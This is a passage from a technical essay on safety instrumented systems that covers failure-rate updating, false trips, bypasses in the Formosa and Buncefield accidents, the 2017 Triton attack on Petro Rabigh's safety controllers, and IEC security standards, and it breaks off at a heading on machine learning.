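All three designs with a single valve drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The last design falls out of the SIL 3 range, while the other two designs with two valves still meet the target. With one valve and partial-stroke testing, the vessel would have about 0.00002 fatal accidents a year, twice what the company tolerates, and the owner could not tell this from the original calculation.

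### Updating the rate in service

Operators can compare the number of failures they find with the number assumed in the design. In a 2008 guideline, SINTEF recommends calculating the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of similar devices by the operating time and the assumed failure rate. For 500 smoke detectors with a rate of 1.0 per million hours, this gives about four hidden failures a year. A plant that finds more than expected should look for the causes, act to reduce future failures and consider testing more often.

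Some Norwegian companies had instead tracked the fraction of tests that failed. SINTEF advises caution with this measure, because devices tested less often accumulate more failures between tests. Counting failures per year avoids this problem, provided the plant tests every device during the period.

Suppose the vessel's owner has 20 valves of the same type and finds four hidden failures in five years, or 876,000 valve-hours. The design rate of 1.5 predicted 1.3 failures. The owner's records alone give 4.6 per million hours, but the estimate would change considerably with one failure more or less. SINTEF therefore combines a small record with the design rate by a Bayesian formula:

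updated rate = (γ + x) / (α + T).

Here x is the number of failures and T the total operating time. The other two values express how much weight the design rate gets. If the owner has no better measure of uncertainty and the design rate λ is at least 0.25 per million hours, SINTEF's method sets γ to 1 and α to 1/λ. The design rate then counts as one failure in 667,000 hours, and the updated rate is

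(1 + 4) / (667,000 + 876,000) = 3.2 per million hours.

This weight is modest for a rate that might come from dozens of failures elsewhere, but the data on Norwegian level transmitters suggest that experience elsewhere should not count for much. SINTEF considers a plant's own data sufficient once the operating hours multiplied by the number of failures exceed three million. The owner's figure is 3.5 million, so using 4.6 would also be acceptable.

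SINTEF has a stricter rule for changing the test interval. A plant must halve the test interval if its own estimate of the failure rate is more than twice the design rate and the whole 90% interval around the estimate lies above the design rate. It may consider doubling the test interval if the estimate is less than half the design rate and the whole 90% interval lies below the design rate. In the guideline's example, a plant with 800 smoke detectors found two failures in two years, whereas 11 would be expected at the design rate of 0.8 per million hours. The plant's estimate is 0.14 per million hours, with a 90% interval of 0.025 to 0.45, so it can consider testing half as often, although SINTEF warns against deciding this on the numbers alone.

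For the owner's 20 valves, the 90% interval runs from 1.6 to 10.4. Its lower end is just above the design rate of 1.5, so the rule requires the owner to halve the test interval. With three failures instead of four, the interval would start at 0.9 and the rule would not require a change. Halving all the test intervals, including the partial stroke's, gives the single-valve design a PFD of 0.0040 with the combined rate of 3.2, but 0.0053 with the plant's own rate of 4.6. Both estimates are acceptable, but the vessel meets its target of 0.005 only with the combined rate.

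The rule can be slow to detect a bad valve. Another of SINTEF's examples has 35 blowdown valves with a design failure rate of 2.9 per million hours, so the expected number of failures in three years is 2.7. The plant would need to find seven before the rule required it to halve the interval. If the true rate were three times the design rate, the plant would still have about a 30% chance of finding six or fewer. The separate instruction to investigate any excess over the expected number is therefore important.

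*New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* (2020), by researchers at SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, offers a second way to judge the proof test interval, which is to compare the PFD that a group of devices has achieved in service with the PFD its budget allows. This is closer to what the owner needs to know, because a valve can fail more often than expected and still stay within its budget. SINTEF updated its guideline in 2021 and again in 2023.

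Better records would improve all these estimates. Håbrekke, Hauge and colleagues (2018), in *Failure rates of safety critical equipment based on inventory attributes*, tried to estimate separate rates for equipment with different features, but found that companies' maintenance systems held too little information on many of the features that experts had suggested. *APOS 2.0*, a Norwegian project with 28 partners that runs from 2023 to 2026, is developing common formats for sharing failure data. Its March 2026 presentation lists updates to the PDS handbook as one use.

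### Ranking designs and false precision

Engineers disagree about how much a PFD proves when its inputs are this uncertain. Abrahamsen and Røed (2010), in *A semi-quantitative approach for verification of Safety Integrity Level requirements*, argue that a calculated PFD is not enough to show that a function meets its required SIL. Their example is a system that isolates an undersea oil well. Its calculated PFD is 0.00022, comfortably within the SIL 3 range, but the crew has never carried out some of the operations, the equipment is new, and the subcontractor has little experience in Norwegian waters.

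They propose that a workshop review such assumptions and rate the uncertainty as low, medium or high before anyone accepts the level. In their example, the workshop might refuse to accept SIL 3 until the plant has lowered the PFD or the uncertainty. This would reveal doubts that a single number doesn't show. But two workshops could easily disagree on whether an uncertainty is medium or high, much as LOPA teams disagreed about similar fuel tanks. Recalculating the PFD with a valve failure rate three times as high would at least show whether the doubt affects the decision.

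The calculation is more dependable for comparing designs. King warns that his input data are "only good to two significant figures (if that)", although his spreadsheet prints many more. He could still show that the new trip was better than the old one, because both used the same valves. An error in the valves' failure rate would raise both PFDs by about the same amount, so the new design would still have the lower PFD.

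Uncertain failure rates also limit comparisons between designs. In the table for the vessel, testing a single valve every six months gives a slightly lower PFD than a monthly partial stroke if the valve's failure rate is 1.5 per million hours, but a slightly higher one if the rate is 4.5. The difference is too small to justify choosing one over the other. Adding a second valve is clearly better at both rates, and that design meets the target until the valve failure rate reaches about 6 per million hours, four times the assumed rate.

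## False trips and switched-off safety functions

The second valve protects the vessel if the failure data are wrong, but it is also one more device that can close by mistake. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish three events that engineers often call by the same name. A spurious operation is the activation of one element without a demand, such as a transmitter reading 13 bar when the pressure is 8 bar. A spurious trip is the activation of the whole function without a demand. A spurious shutdown is a partial or full stop of the process without a demand. With three transmitters voting 2oo3, one false high reading is only a spurious operation. If a second transmitter also gives a false high reading, the feed closes, and any equipment that depends on the vessel may have to stop too.

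### Causes of false trips

Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, add up the rates of three causes of false trips: internal failures, false demands, and detected dangerous faults that make the system shut the plant down. The slides also list the loss of shared utilities, such as power. The table applies this to the vessel's simplest design, with one transmitter and one valve. The equipment rates are those used earlier, and the last two rates are also illustrative.

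| Cause | False trips per year |
|---|---|
| Safe failures, such as a burnt-out coil or a transmitter that drifts high | 0.03 |
| Detected dangerous faults, if the logic solver responds by closing the feed | 0.01 |
| Loss of compressed air or power | 0.05 |
| False demands | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.19 |

The feed therefore closes unnecessarily about once every five years, and the equipment's own failures cause only a fifth of these false trips. A plant with 100 such functions would have a false trip about every three weeks.

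*Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) describes trips from a loss of power as a side effect of fail-safe design. Because the valves close when they lose power or air, a cut cable doesn't endanger people, but one failed air compressor can close every valve on the site.

Lundteigen and Rausand divide false demands into two types. A flame detector may react to reflected sunlight, or it may correctly detect a flame that comes from a welder's torch. On the vessel, a brief pressure pulse in the pipe to the transmitter could produce a reading of 13 bar while the vessel stayed at 8 bar. The noise filter described earlier was presumably meant to prevent trips like this, but it left the safety function unable to respond to a fast rise in pressure.

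### The cost of stopping and restarting

In 1972, Green called an unneeded shutdown "a hazard in the availability sense". Besides the lost production, stopping and starting put extra stress on the plant's equipment. Some false trips are dangerous in themselves. Lundteigen and Rausand cite an airbag that inflates while someone is driving, and an oil and gas separator's outlet valve that closes while fluid is still flowing into the separator.

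Restarting is also risky because operators have to take the plant through conditions that are rare in normal running. Suppose one in 10,000 restarts of the vessel kills someone. At 0.19 false trips a year, that would be 0.000019 deaths a year, almost twice the 0.00001 that the company tolerates from a burst. The PFD doesn't include these deaths, so a designer who adds equipment to lower it could make the vessel more dangerous overall.

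False trips can also change whether extra protection is worth its cost. The earlier cost-benefit example compared a second valve costing £20,000 with about £50,000 of avoided damage and deaths over 25 years. The second valve adds about 0.3 false closures in that time. If each closure costs £200,000 in lost production, the valve's total cost rises to about £79,000. The case for the valve is then much weaker, though a British owner might still have to fit it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

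### Voting against both kinds of failure

If either of two transmitters can trip the plant (1oo2), a single false reading closes the feed. Requiring both to agree (2oo2) prevents this, but then a single frozen transmitter can block a needed trip. In general, a k-out-of-n group can tolerate n − k failures that would block a trip, which is its hardware fault tolerance, and k − 1 false signals without tripping.

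Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the false trip rate of a 2oo3 group in much the same way as a PFD. The first of three channels fails safe at the rate 3λ_S, where λ_S is the rate of safe failures in one channel. A trip follows if either of the other two also fails before technicians have repaired the first, which has a probability of about 2λ_S × MTTR. Adding common causes gives

false trip rate (2oo3) ≈ 6[(1 − β)λ_S]² × MTTR + βλ_S.

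For 2oo2, the factor of 6 becomes 2. The slides give the 1oo2 rate as 2λ_S in one place and (2 − β)λ_S in another. The second is the better estimate because a single cause that affects both channels produces one trip, not two.

The table gives results for the vessel's transmitters, with yearly tests, eight-hour repairs and a β of 10% for both kinds of failure. It includes only false trips that start with a safe failure of a transmitter.

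| Voting | Dangerous faults it can withstand | False signals it can withstand | PFD | One false trip in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0013 | 150 years |
| 1oo2 | 1 | 0 | 0.00013 | 80 years |
| 2oo2 | 0 | 1 | 0.0025 | 1,500 years |
| 2oo3 | 1 | 1 | 0.00014 | 1,500 years |

Compared with a single transmitter, 1oo2 cuts the PFD by a factor of ten but nearly doubles the false trips. 2oo2 does the opposite, nearly doubling the PFD and cutting false trips by a factor of ten. 2oo3 comes close to 1oo2 on PFD and to 2oo2 on false trips, but it requires buying and testing a third transmitter.

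The figure of 1,500 years depends almost entirely on β, which may differ between false trips and dangerous failures. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the checklist in IEC 61508-6 may not suit false trips. For example, a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early. If 30% of the transmitters' safe failures had shared causes, the 2oo3 group would trip falsely once in 500 years.

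The formulas also differ. For two of the vessel's transmitters voting 1oo2, the Norwegian authors' formula gives one false trip in 78 years, while the ISA formula printed beside it gives one in 45. Most of the gap arises because the ISA formula includes shutdowns triggered by a detected dangerous fault in either transmitter. An owner who keeps the plant running on the working transmitter during a repair would get an interval closer to 78 years. Qi, Kan and colleagues (2020), in *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems*, have since proposed formulas for any k-out-of-n arrangement.

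Voting does not prevent a false trip when a false demand reaches every transmitter or when the air supply fails. If half the vessel's false demands affect only one transmitter, replacing a single transmitter with three in 2oo3 voting reduces the overall false trip rate from one in five years to one in seven or eight years.

Valves are harder to arrange. Two in series vote 1oo2, and they close falsely about once in 40 years, compared with once in 76 for a single valve. A 2oo2 arrangement needs two parallel pipes with a valve in each, so that one false closure leaves the other pipe open. But gas then keeps flowing into the vessel if either valve sticks open, which raises the valves' PFD to 0.012, too high for SIL 2. Most owners of a vessel like this one would probably accept the false closures of the series arrangement.

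### Why the standards set no limit

IEC 61508 counts spurious activations as safe failures, so they raise the safe failure fraction. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, IEC 61511 requires designers to estimate the rate of false trips and consider it when choosing a design, but gives no method for doing so. OREDA, the offshore database, classes these failures as critical because they stop production.

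This difference in treatment mostly follows from who bears the loss. A missed trip can kill people who had no part in choosing the PFD, so a standard has good reason to limit it. A false trip mainly costs the owner money, and an hour's lost production may be trivial at one plant but ruinous at another. This reasoning is weak in one respect, because a false trip leads to a restart, which also puts the people near the vessel at risk.

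Some engineers have proposed a scale of spurious trip levels (STLs) to complement the SILs. Each level covers a tenfold band of the probability that a function fails safe, from 0.01 to 0.1 at STL 1 and from 0.001 to 0.01 at STL 2, and the scale has no highest level. A company chooses the level it needs based on the cost of a false trip. In one example, the company needs STL 1 if a trip costs €100,000 to €500,000, STL 3 if it costs €1 million to €5 million, and STL 6 if it costs €20 million to €50 million.

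Over a year, the vessel's trip does not reach even STL 1, because the probability of a false trip is about 17%. STL 3 requires a probability below 0.1%. The single valve alone exceeds this limit by a factor of 13, so to reach STL 3 the owner would have to rebuild the feed line with parallel valves, which would make missed trips more likely.

The example scale is also oddly steep. The average loss falls from €50,000 a year at the top of STL 1 (0.1 × €500,000) to €50 a year at the top of STL 6 (0.000001 × €50 million). A company might well pay extra to avoid a ruinous loss, but it should decide how much extra for itself rather than copy the amount from an example.

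### What 72 hours of bypass costs

A bypass deliberately disables all or part of a safety function. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, counts overriding, disconnecting or forcing a device for testing, maintenance or start-up as a bypass. Plants need bypasses for all three purposes, but they may also use one to keep running when a function has tripped falsely several times and nobody has found the fault. Lundteigen and Rausand list lost confidence in the system among the effects of false trips, but they give no figures on how often it leads to a bypass.

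Suppose operators bypass the vessel's trip for 72 hours a year, perhaps while waiting for a new transmitter. The bypass makes the function unavailable for 72/8,760 = 0.0082 of the time, in addition to the time lost to failures that the PFD already includes.

| Design | Calculated PFD | With 72 hours of bypass a year | Yearly bypass that the 0.005 target allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transmitter, one valve | 0.0081 | 0.0163 | None |
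| The same, with a monthly partial stroke | 0.0045 | 0.0127 | 4 hours |
| One transmitter, two valves | 0.0022 | 0.0104 | 24 hours |
| Two transmitters, two valves | 0.0011 | 0.0093 | 35 hours |
| The same, tested every six months | 0.0005 | 0.0087 | 39 hours |

Three days of bypass double the unavailability of the simplest design and move the design with one transmitter and two valves out of SIL 2. With the bypass, even the best design is slightly worse than the simplest design without it. The unavailability of a SIL 3 function has to stay below 0.001, which is less than nine hours a year from all causes.

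As with repairs, disconnecting one channel raises the PFD far less than disconnecting the whole function. Bypassing one transmitter in a 1oo2 pair for 72 hours adds only about 0.0082 × 0.0013 = 0.00001 to the PFD, nearly 800 times less than disabling the whole trip for the same period.

These calculations assume that a demand is no more likely during a bypass than at any other time. But operators often bypass a function during start-up or because its readings look wrong, and a strange reading may be the first sign of a real problem. If one demand in 20 came during those 72 hours, the bypass would add 0.05 to the probability of a missed trip instead of 0.008.

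### Formosa Plastics, 2004

On 23 April 2004, an explosion killed five workers and seriously injured three at a plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, that made PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas. The operator involved was among the dead, so the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), reconstructs the likely sequence of events from physical evidence and survivors' accounts.

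An operator was washing out an empty reactor and went down to the lower floor to drain it. There he seems to have turned to the wrong group of reactors and stopped at one that held a full batch at about 70 pounds per square inch (psi). Its bottom valve did not open because an interlock kept it shut whenever the reactor's pressure was above 10 psi. No display on that floor showed that the reactor was running, and operators there did not normally carry radios. He probably believed that the valve was faulty, and he opened it by connecting an emergency air hose directly to its actuator. About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped and exploded within minutes.

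A previous owner, Borden Chemical, had provided the hose for emergencies. If a reaction ran out of control, operators were supposed to connect the reactor to an empty one, which meant opening the bottom valve at high pressure. A supervisor had to authorise this but did not have to watch, and anyone could use the hose without leaving a trace. A 1992 hazard study had recommended a bypass that needed a supervisor's key. Two months before the explosion, another operator had used a hose without permission and emptied a running reactor by mistake. Managers set a deadline of 1 April for a new design but could not agree on what it should be.

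The interlock worked on the night of the explosion, so the batch would have escaped even if its PFD had been zero. Adding the hours of bypass to the PFD, as in the table above, would not have revealed the danger either, because the hose was probably connected for only a few minutes a year. Those minutes coincided with the demand, because the interlock kept the valve closed and this led the operator to override it. The danger depended on how often an operator at the wrong reactor would connect the hose. This happened at least twice in 2004, but nobody knows how often the interlock made someone stop and think. The Board concludes that a LOPA would probably have given the interlock no credit as a protection layer.

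The accident is weaker evidence that false trips lead to bypasses. The plant had the hose because one of its emergency procedures conflicted with the interlock, and the Board does not report that the interlock often acted without cause.

### Buncefield, 2005

The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot on 11 December 2005 injured more than 40 people and led to the LOPA studies of fuel tanks described earlier. Tank 912 had a gauge to display its level and set off three alarms, and a separate high-level switch to shut off the incoming petrol. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's joint regulator for major accident hazards, explains how both failed.

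At 3:05 that morning the gauge stuck while the tank was filling, so none of its alarms could sound. The high-level switch did not respond either, and petrol began to overflow at 5:37. More than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour ignited just after six.

Technicians tested the switch by raising a lever to simulate a full tank, then returning it to horizontal, where a padlock was supposed to hold it. The lever could also drop below horizontal, because the maker sold the same switch for detecting low levels. Dropping it that far disabled the switch on a tank like this one. The maker did not explain this to the installers, who seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. So after its periodic tests, the switch was either disabled or liable to become disabled.

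Technicians can leave a switch disabled after testing it, the kind of error that Cass described at ICI in 1982. Testing more often does not prevent it. If they leave the switch disabled after one test in a hundred, they add 0.01 to its probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is enough to take it out of SIL 2. The switch at Buncefield could pass every test and still not work afterwards. IChemE notes that operating staff there doubted the switch even though maintenance tests showed that it worked.

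The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Sometimes supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and they did not always record the fault. The operations manager did not know how often it happened. A gauge that sticks during filling can create a demand on the switch, which affects the accident frequency. At 14 times in 102 days, the gauge would stick about 50 times a year. If only one in ten of these led to a demand, there would be five demands on the switch a year, and an assessment based on one demand in ten years would understate the demand rate by a factor of 50. According to an account published by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, the gauging system could warn when a level did not move as expected, but nobody appears to have set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

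The depot had also knowingly operated tanks without a working switch. Tank 912 stayed in use for about three months in 2004 after people knew its old switch had failed, and the busy Tank 911 ran without one for at least nine months. Averaged over 25 years, nine months without a switch adds 0.03 to the PFD, so the function would be no better than SIL 1 even if the switch worked perfectly for the rest of that time.

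### Rules for bypasses

Bypasses can add more risk than all hardware failures combined, so IEC 61511 restricts them. Schneider Electric, a maker of safety systems, quotes the standard as allowing a plant to keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazards analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Operators need procedures to follow before and during the bypass and when removing it, a limit on how long it may last, and training on the bypass switches. The consultancy Kenexis discusses the clauses on time limits, compensating measures and forcing (fixing a signal at a chosen value in the logic solver) in a podcast episode.

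HSE expects plants to have procedures for authorising, securing, recording, monitoring and reviewing overrides. The guidance that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites also covers whether the bypass method is appropriate and requires staff to tell everyone affected. Keyed switches or passwords can support the written procedure. At Formosa, a toggle switch could disable the gas detectors, and only its position showed that somebody had used it.

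A compensating measure can greatly reduce the risk that a bypass adds. Suppose a technician's only job during the vessel's 72 hours of bypass is to watch a separate pressure gauge and close the feed by hand if the pressure rises. If he fails one time in ten, the bypass adds 0.0008 to the PFD instead of 0.0082, and the design with one transmitter and two valves meets its target with a PFD of 0.0030. This works only if he has his own way to stop the feed and is not the operator whose alarm response is already counted in the LOPA. He should also stand well away from the vessel. If he stands beside it, somebody is present all the time instead of 20% of the time, so his watching only halves the risk of a death.

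After the explosion in Illinois, three other Formosa plants adopted rules of this kind. A manager must sign a permit naming the alternative safeguards, and staff must reassess each bypass every 24 hours. The Board thought such a policy, together with physical control over the air hoses, would probably have prevented the accident.

Physical controls can fail as well. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, two locks secured each reactor's bottom valve. The cleaning operator held one key and the control room operator the other. In May 2005 the control room operator handed over the second key, as the plant's policy required. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and transferred a running batch, releasing about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. Because the procedure gave one person both keys, the locks no longer served as two independent checks. LOPA analysts sometimes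 make a similar mistake when they count the same operator twice.

These investigations show how bypass rules fail, but not how often plants follow them, because investigators mostly visit sites where something has gone wrong. A plant's own records would be better evidence of how often the rules are followed. If the logic solver logs every bypass, the vessel's owner can add up the hours each year and compare the total with the 24 hours that the two-valve design allows. The log would miss an air hose or a fallen lever, so somebody also has to inspect the equipment.

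## The 2017 attack on a plant's safety system

In 2017 investigators found malware, or hostile software, in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Security researchers call it Triton or Trisis. Somebody had written it to stop the controllers from protecting the plant, whereas the operator who overrode an interlock at Formosa was trying to do his job.

### Two shutdowns without a cause

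E&E News, an American energy news service, reconstructed the events from documents and interviews, many of them anonymous. On a Saturday in June 2017, a safety controller stopped part of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea, although everything seemed to be working normally. Specialists from Schneider Electric, which made the controller, tested it on site and in a laboratory. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

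On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the complex again. The control room engineers saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time the search went further, and a team led by Saudi Aramco, a part-owner, discovered the malware, which had compromised at least six controllers. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, a March 2022 press release, prosecutors believe the malware was meant to make the safety systems operate unsafely while appearing to work normally. That alone would not have caused an accident, which would also have required a demand, a condition in which the safety system has to act. But investigators concluded that the intruders had also broken into the ordinary control system, so they might have been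 able to create a demand. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the investigation, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide and explosions from high pressure and temperature.

The attackers apparently did not intend either shutdown. According to the Department of Justice, the malware caused a fault, and the safety systems shut down the refinery in response. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) attributes the August shutdown to a failed check of the controller's own program. Both events were spurious trips, since no process limit had been exceeded. The fail-safe design that makes such trips common exposed the attack, though only at the second shutdown. An owner who was tired of false trips and bypassed the controller in June might have lost the only warning of the attack.

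Only part of the evidence about who carried out the attack is public. In October 2018, the security company FireEye blamed a Moscow research institute, TsNIIKhM, but acknowledged that it had no specific evidence that the institute had built the malware. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War* (2022), the institute was responsible for the malware. The Treasury sanctioned the institute in October 2020, and its employee Evgeny Gladkikh and two of its directors in March 2022.

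A grand jury indicted Gladkikh in June 2021 on three counts, two of which carry up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors also allege that the group tried and failed to break into the computers of an American refinery company in 2018. No court has tested these allegations. The indictment does not name the plant attacked in 2017, but Hart Energy reports that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts had identified it as Petro Rabigh.

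### Failures that somebody intends

An attacker who causes a failure deliberately usually relies on an error in the plant's design or in how people run it, but chooses when and how to exploit that error. The failure is therefore neither random nor systematic in the sense used so far.

The faulty noise filter in the vessel's logic solver defeats the trip only in the 2% of accidental demands that are fast. But someone who knows about the fault and controls the feed valve would open the valve quickly every time, so the probability of failure on that person's demands is 1. Tests on a realistic mix of demands would still give a probability of 0.02, which is correct for accidents.

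Redundancy and proof tests also lose much of their value. Two logic solvers that run the same program can receive the same altered version, which makes the attack a common cause failure of every channel. Malware that imitates normal operation could let the trip pass its yearly test and disable it the next day. The certificate would stay the same in both cases. Cusimano and Gale (2018), in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, warn that a SIL rating does not make a system immune to physical or cyber threats, and that owners who skip a security assessment may have a false sense of security.

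### When demand and failure come together

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD is valid only if the cause of the demand is independent of the state of the trip. An intruder can break that independence by acting on both. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a textbook chapter, points out that an intruder can create a hazard, make an existing one more frequent, or stop the safety function from working. On the vessel, someone who controlled both computer systems could do all three within a minute.

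The best of the vessel's designs has two transmitters and two valves, is tested every six months, and has a PFD of 0.0005. Accidental demands reach the trip 0.01 times a year. Suppose that a capable attacker takes over both systems once in 1,000 years, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| | Accidental demands | Attack, treated as an ordinary demand | Attack, with the trip disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
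| Events per year | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Probability that the trip fails | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Bursts per year | 0.000005 | 0.0000005 | 0.001 |

The true figure is 2,000 times higher than the one in the middle column, which an analyst gets by adding the attack to the list of initiating events and multiplying as usual. An analyst who relied on the lower figure would wrongly conclude that attacks hardly matter.

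A more reliable trip would not bring the risk within the company's limit. The company tolerates 0.00001 deaths a year, which allows 0.00005 bursts a year if people are nearby 20% of the time. Even if the trip's PFD were zero, attacks would cause bursts at twenty times that rate. The 20% figure may also be too low, because an attacker might wait until somebody is nearby.

The attack would also barely change the trip's average unavailability. Disabling the trip for one hour in 25 years raises that average by 0.000005, about 1% of the PFD, but the vessel bursts if the intruder opens the feed during that hour.

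*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends fault trees where layers of protection depend on one another. A fault tree for the vessel could show "intruder controls both systems" as a single event that leads directly to a burst. This accounts for the dependence, but the analyst still needs a frequency for that event.

### What the standards ask for

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 already included malevolent and unauthorised action in the hazard analysis. If that analysis shows that a security threat is reasonably foreseeable, the edition recommends a threat analysis, then a vulnerability analysis to specify security requirements. The edition's part on hardware and systems does not mention security.

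The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 went further. Clause 8.2.4 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system, covering the devices connected to it, the threats, the possible consequences and their likelihood, and any further risk reduction. Clause 11.2.12 requires a design with the "necessary resilience" against the risks found. IEC (2026) still includes this edition in the set of documents it sells.

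*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* argues that these clauses are far too weak. IEC 61508 calls for analyses but no specific protective action. IEC 61511 requires control over access to the safety system but gives no advice on who should have it. The chapter says the clauses would not eliminate any of the weaknesses that Chatham House, a British research institute, had recorded at nuclear plants, but leaves the detailed demonstration to the reader "as an exercise". The complaint is fair for the mandatory text, but the guidance in Part 2 of IEC 61511 is more concrete and includes a worked example with the safety system in separate enclosures and not connected to the internet.

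Cusimano and Gale, who work for an engineering consultancy, complain that the standard refers its readers to 479 pages of other documents. Their own method resembles a hazard study. A team maps the safety system and everything connected to it, then picks an accident from the plant's existing hazard study that a control failure could cause or that the safety system guards against. For the vessel, the team would ask who could cause the burst, what weakness they could use, and what would prevent it.

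IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), published as technical report IEC TR 63069, gives guidance on using the safety standard together with IEC 62443, the series on security for industrial control systems. It keeps safety and security as separate domains, each with its own risk assessment, and both assessments feed into a higher-level one. It also defines a "security environment" as an area where all relevant countermeasures are in place and effective. An engineer could reasonably treat the vessel's PFD as valid only inside such an environment.

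IEC 62443 has four security levels of its own. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) lists them by the attacker each is meant to resist.

| Security level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or unintended violation | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Simple | Low | General | Low |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
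| SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

A Schneider Electric director described the attackers at Petro Rabigh as having "unlimited resources", which suggests security level (SL) 4. Security levels resemble SILs, but they are not based on failure probabilities, and Braband finds no simple match between the two scales. A SIL 1 trip at a politically exposed plant may need SL 4.

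Owners also set a separate security level for each of seven groups of requirements, such as system integrity, data confidentiality and restricted data flow. The vessel might need SL 3 for integrity but only SL 1 for confidentiality, since its pressure doesn't need to be kept secret. Each group can be set to any level from 0 to 4, so there are 5⁷ = 78,125 possible combinations. The owner must then compare the target levels with those the design can provide and those the finished plant achieves.

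The third edition of IEC 61508 keeps this division of labour. The version put to the final vote limits the mandatory requirements on malevolent action to the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to IEC 62443 and IEC TR 63069 for the rest. Under the scope of the 2025 draft, as published by the British standards body, protective measures were also "essential" in all relevant phases once an assessment found a foreseeable cyber risk. The scope summary for the final version does not include that statement.

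It makes sense to treat safety and security separately, because sixteen years passed between the second and third editions of IEC 61508, while a newly discovered weakness can suddenly make a security measure obsolete. But this separation means that a company can meet every numeric target in the standard without setting any limit on the chance of an attack.

### Can an attack have a probability?

IEC 61511 calls for an estimate of the likelihood of security events, and engineers disagree about whether anyone can provide one. Braband, who works on railway safety at Siemens, thinks no one can. He argues that past experience is a poor guide because the threat can change as soon as a new vulnerability becomes known, and that targeted attacks do not occur at random. He adds that safety authorities find it hard to approve a system based on subjective probabilities.

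His best example is a draft of IEC 62443-3-2 that was voted down. It scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplied the scores, and divided the product by 4, which it called the tolerable risk without justifying the figure. The security level (SL) was the result minus a quarter, rounded down. A "likely" threat (4) with "minor" impact (2) scores 8 and needs SL 1. But the scores only put the categories in order, so 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 would work equally well for likelihood. The same threat would then score 10 (5 × 2) and need SL 2.

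*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) therefore advises against calculating security risks. It keeps the risk matrix but uses it only to sort threats. The assessor starts with SL 1 in all seven groups and raises the level for individual groups until every threat is tolerable. A German railway standard that Braband describes uses the attacker's capability instead of likelihood.

Cusimano and Gale reply that people responsible for the Olympic Games assess the risk of deliberate acts all the time. They split likelihood into threat and vulnerability, and then into smaller questions, such as how often an attacker comes into contact with the system and how well the system resists. They concede that no database of cyber event frequencies exists and that their likelihoods are mostly relative to one another. In practice, their method is close to Braband's sorted matrix.

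*Cyber LOPA* (2020) includes attack probabilities in the layer of protection calculation. With these included, the safety function in its chemical reactor example needs a risk reduction factor above 117. The figure is given to three digits, but it depends on inputs that nobody can check against records, such as a probability of 0.1 for one step of an attack on the control system.

The vessel's owner can calculate that successful attacks must happen less than once in 20,000 years, or no trip will be good enough. By the rule for failure-free operation, confirming this with 95% confidence would take 60,000 plant-years without an attack. Ten thousand similar plants would accumulate that in six years, but their average would mean little for any one plant, because attackers choose their targets, as they chose Petro Rabigh. A political crisis could also change the vessel's risk in a day, whereas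 a valve's failure rate changes over years. Braband is right that no owner can show compliance with a failure budget this way. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows how much the vessel's safety depends on keeping an intruder from controlling both systems.

### Devices that no network reaches

A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure overcomes it. The valve has no program and no cable, so an intruder on the network cannot hold it shut. Its failures don't depend on when an attack happens, so its PFD is still the probability that it will fail when needed during an attack.

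*Differences between semi-quantitative and quantitative approaches for probabilistic assessment of technological risks* (2015), a French comparison of methods, rates relief valves at the lowest confidence level, which corresponds to a risk reduction factor of ten. That would reduce the frequency of vessel bursts caused by attacks from 0.001 to 0.0001 a year, which is still twice the tolerable figure. The owner could reach the tolerable figure by installing a more reliable relief valve or testing the valve more often, without having to predict what attackers will do.

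The IEC notes in its 2025 draft that safety usually depends on systems using several technologies, including mechanical ones. A narrow orifice in the feed pipe would limit how fast an intruder could fill the vessel, and a stronger vessel would remove the hazard. But a relief valve sized for one jammed control valve may be too small if an attacker opens several feeds at once, and if the gas is toxic, releasing it is itself an accident. Someone on site can also block the relief valve by closing an isolation valve beneath it.

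A plant can lose this kind of protection without anyone noticing. When the British site described earlier replaced its pressure switches with transmitters and a safety computer, the calculated PFD improved. The calculation did not account for the fact that the old switches had no software to alter.

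## Machine learning inside safety functions, 2010 to 2026

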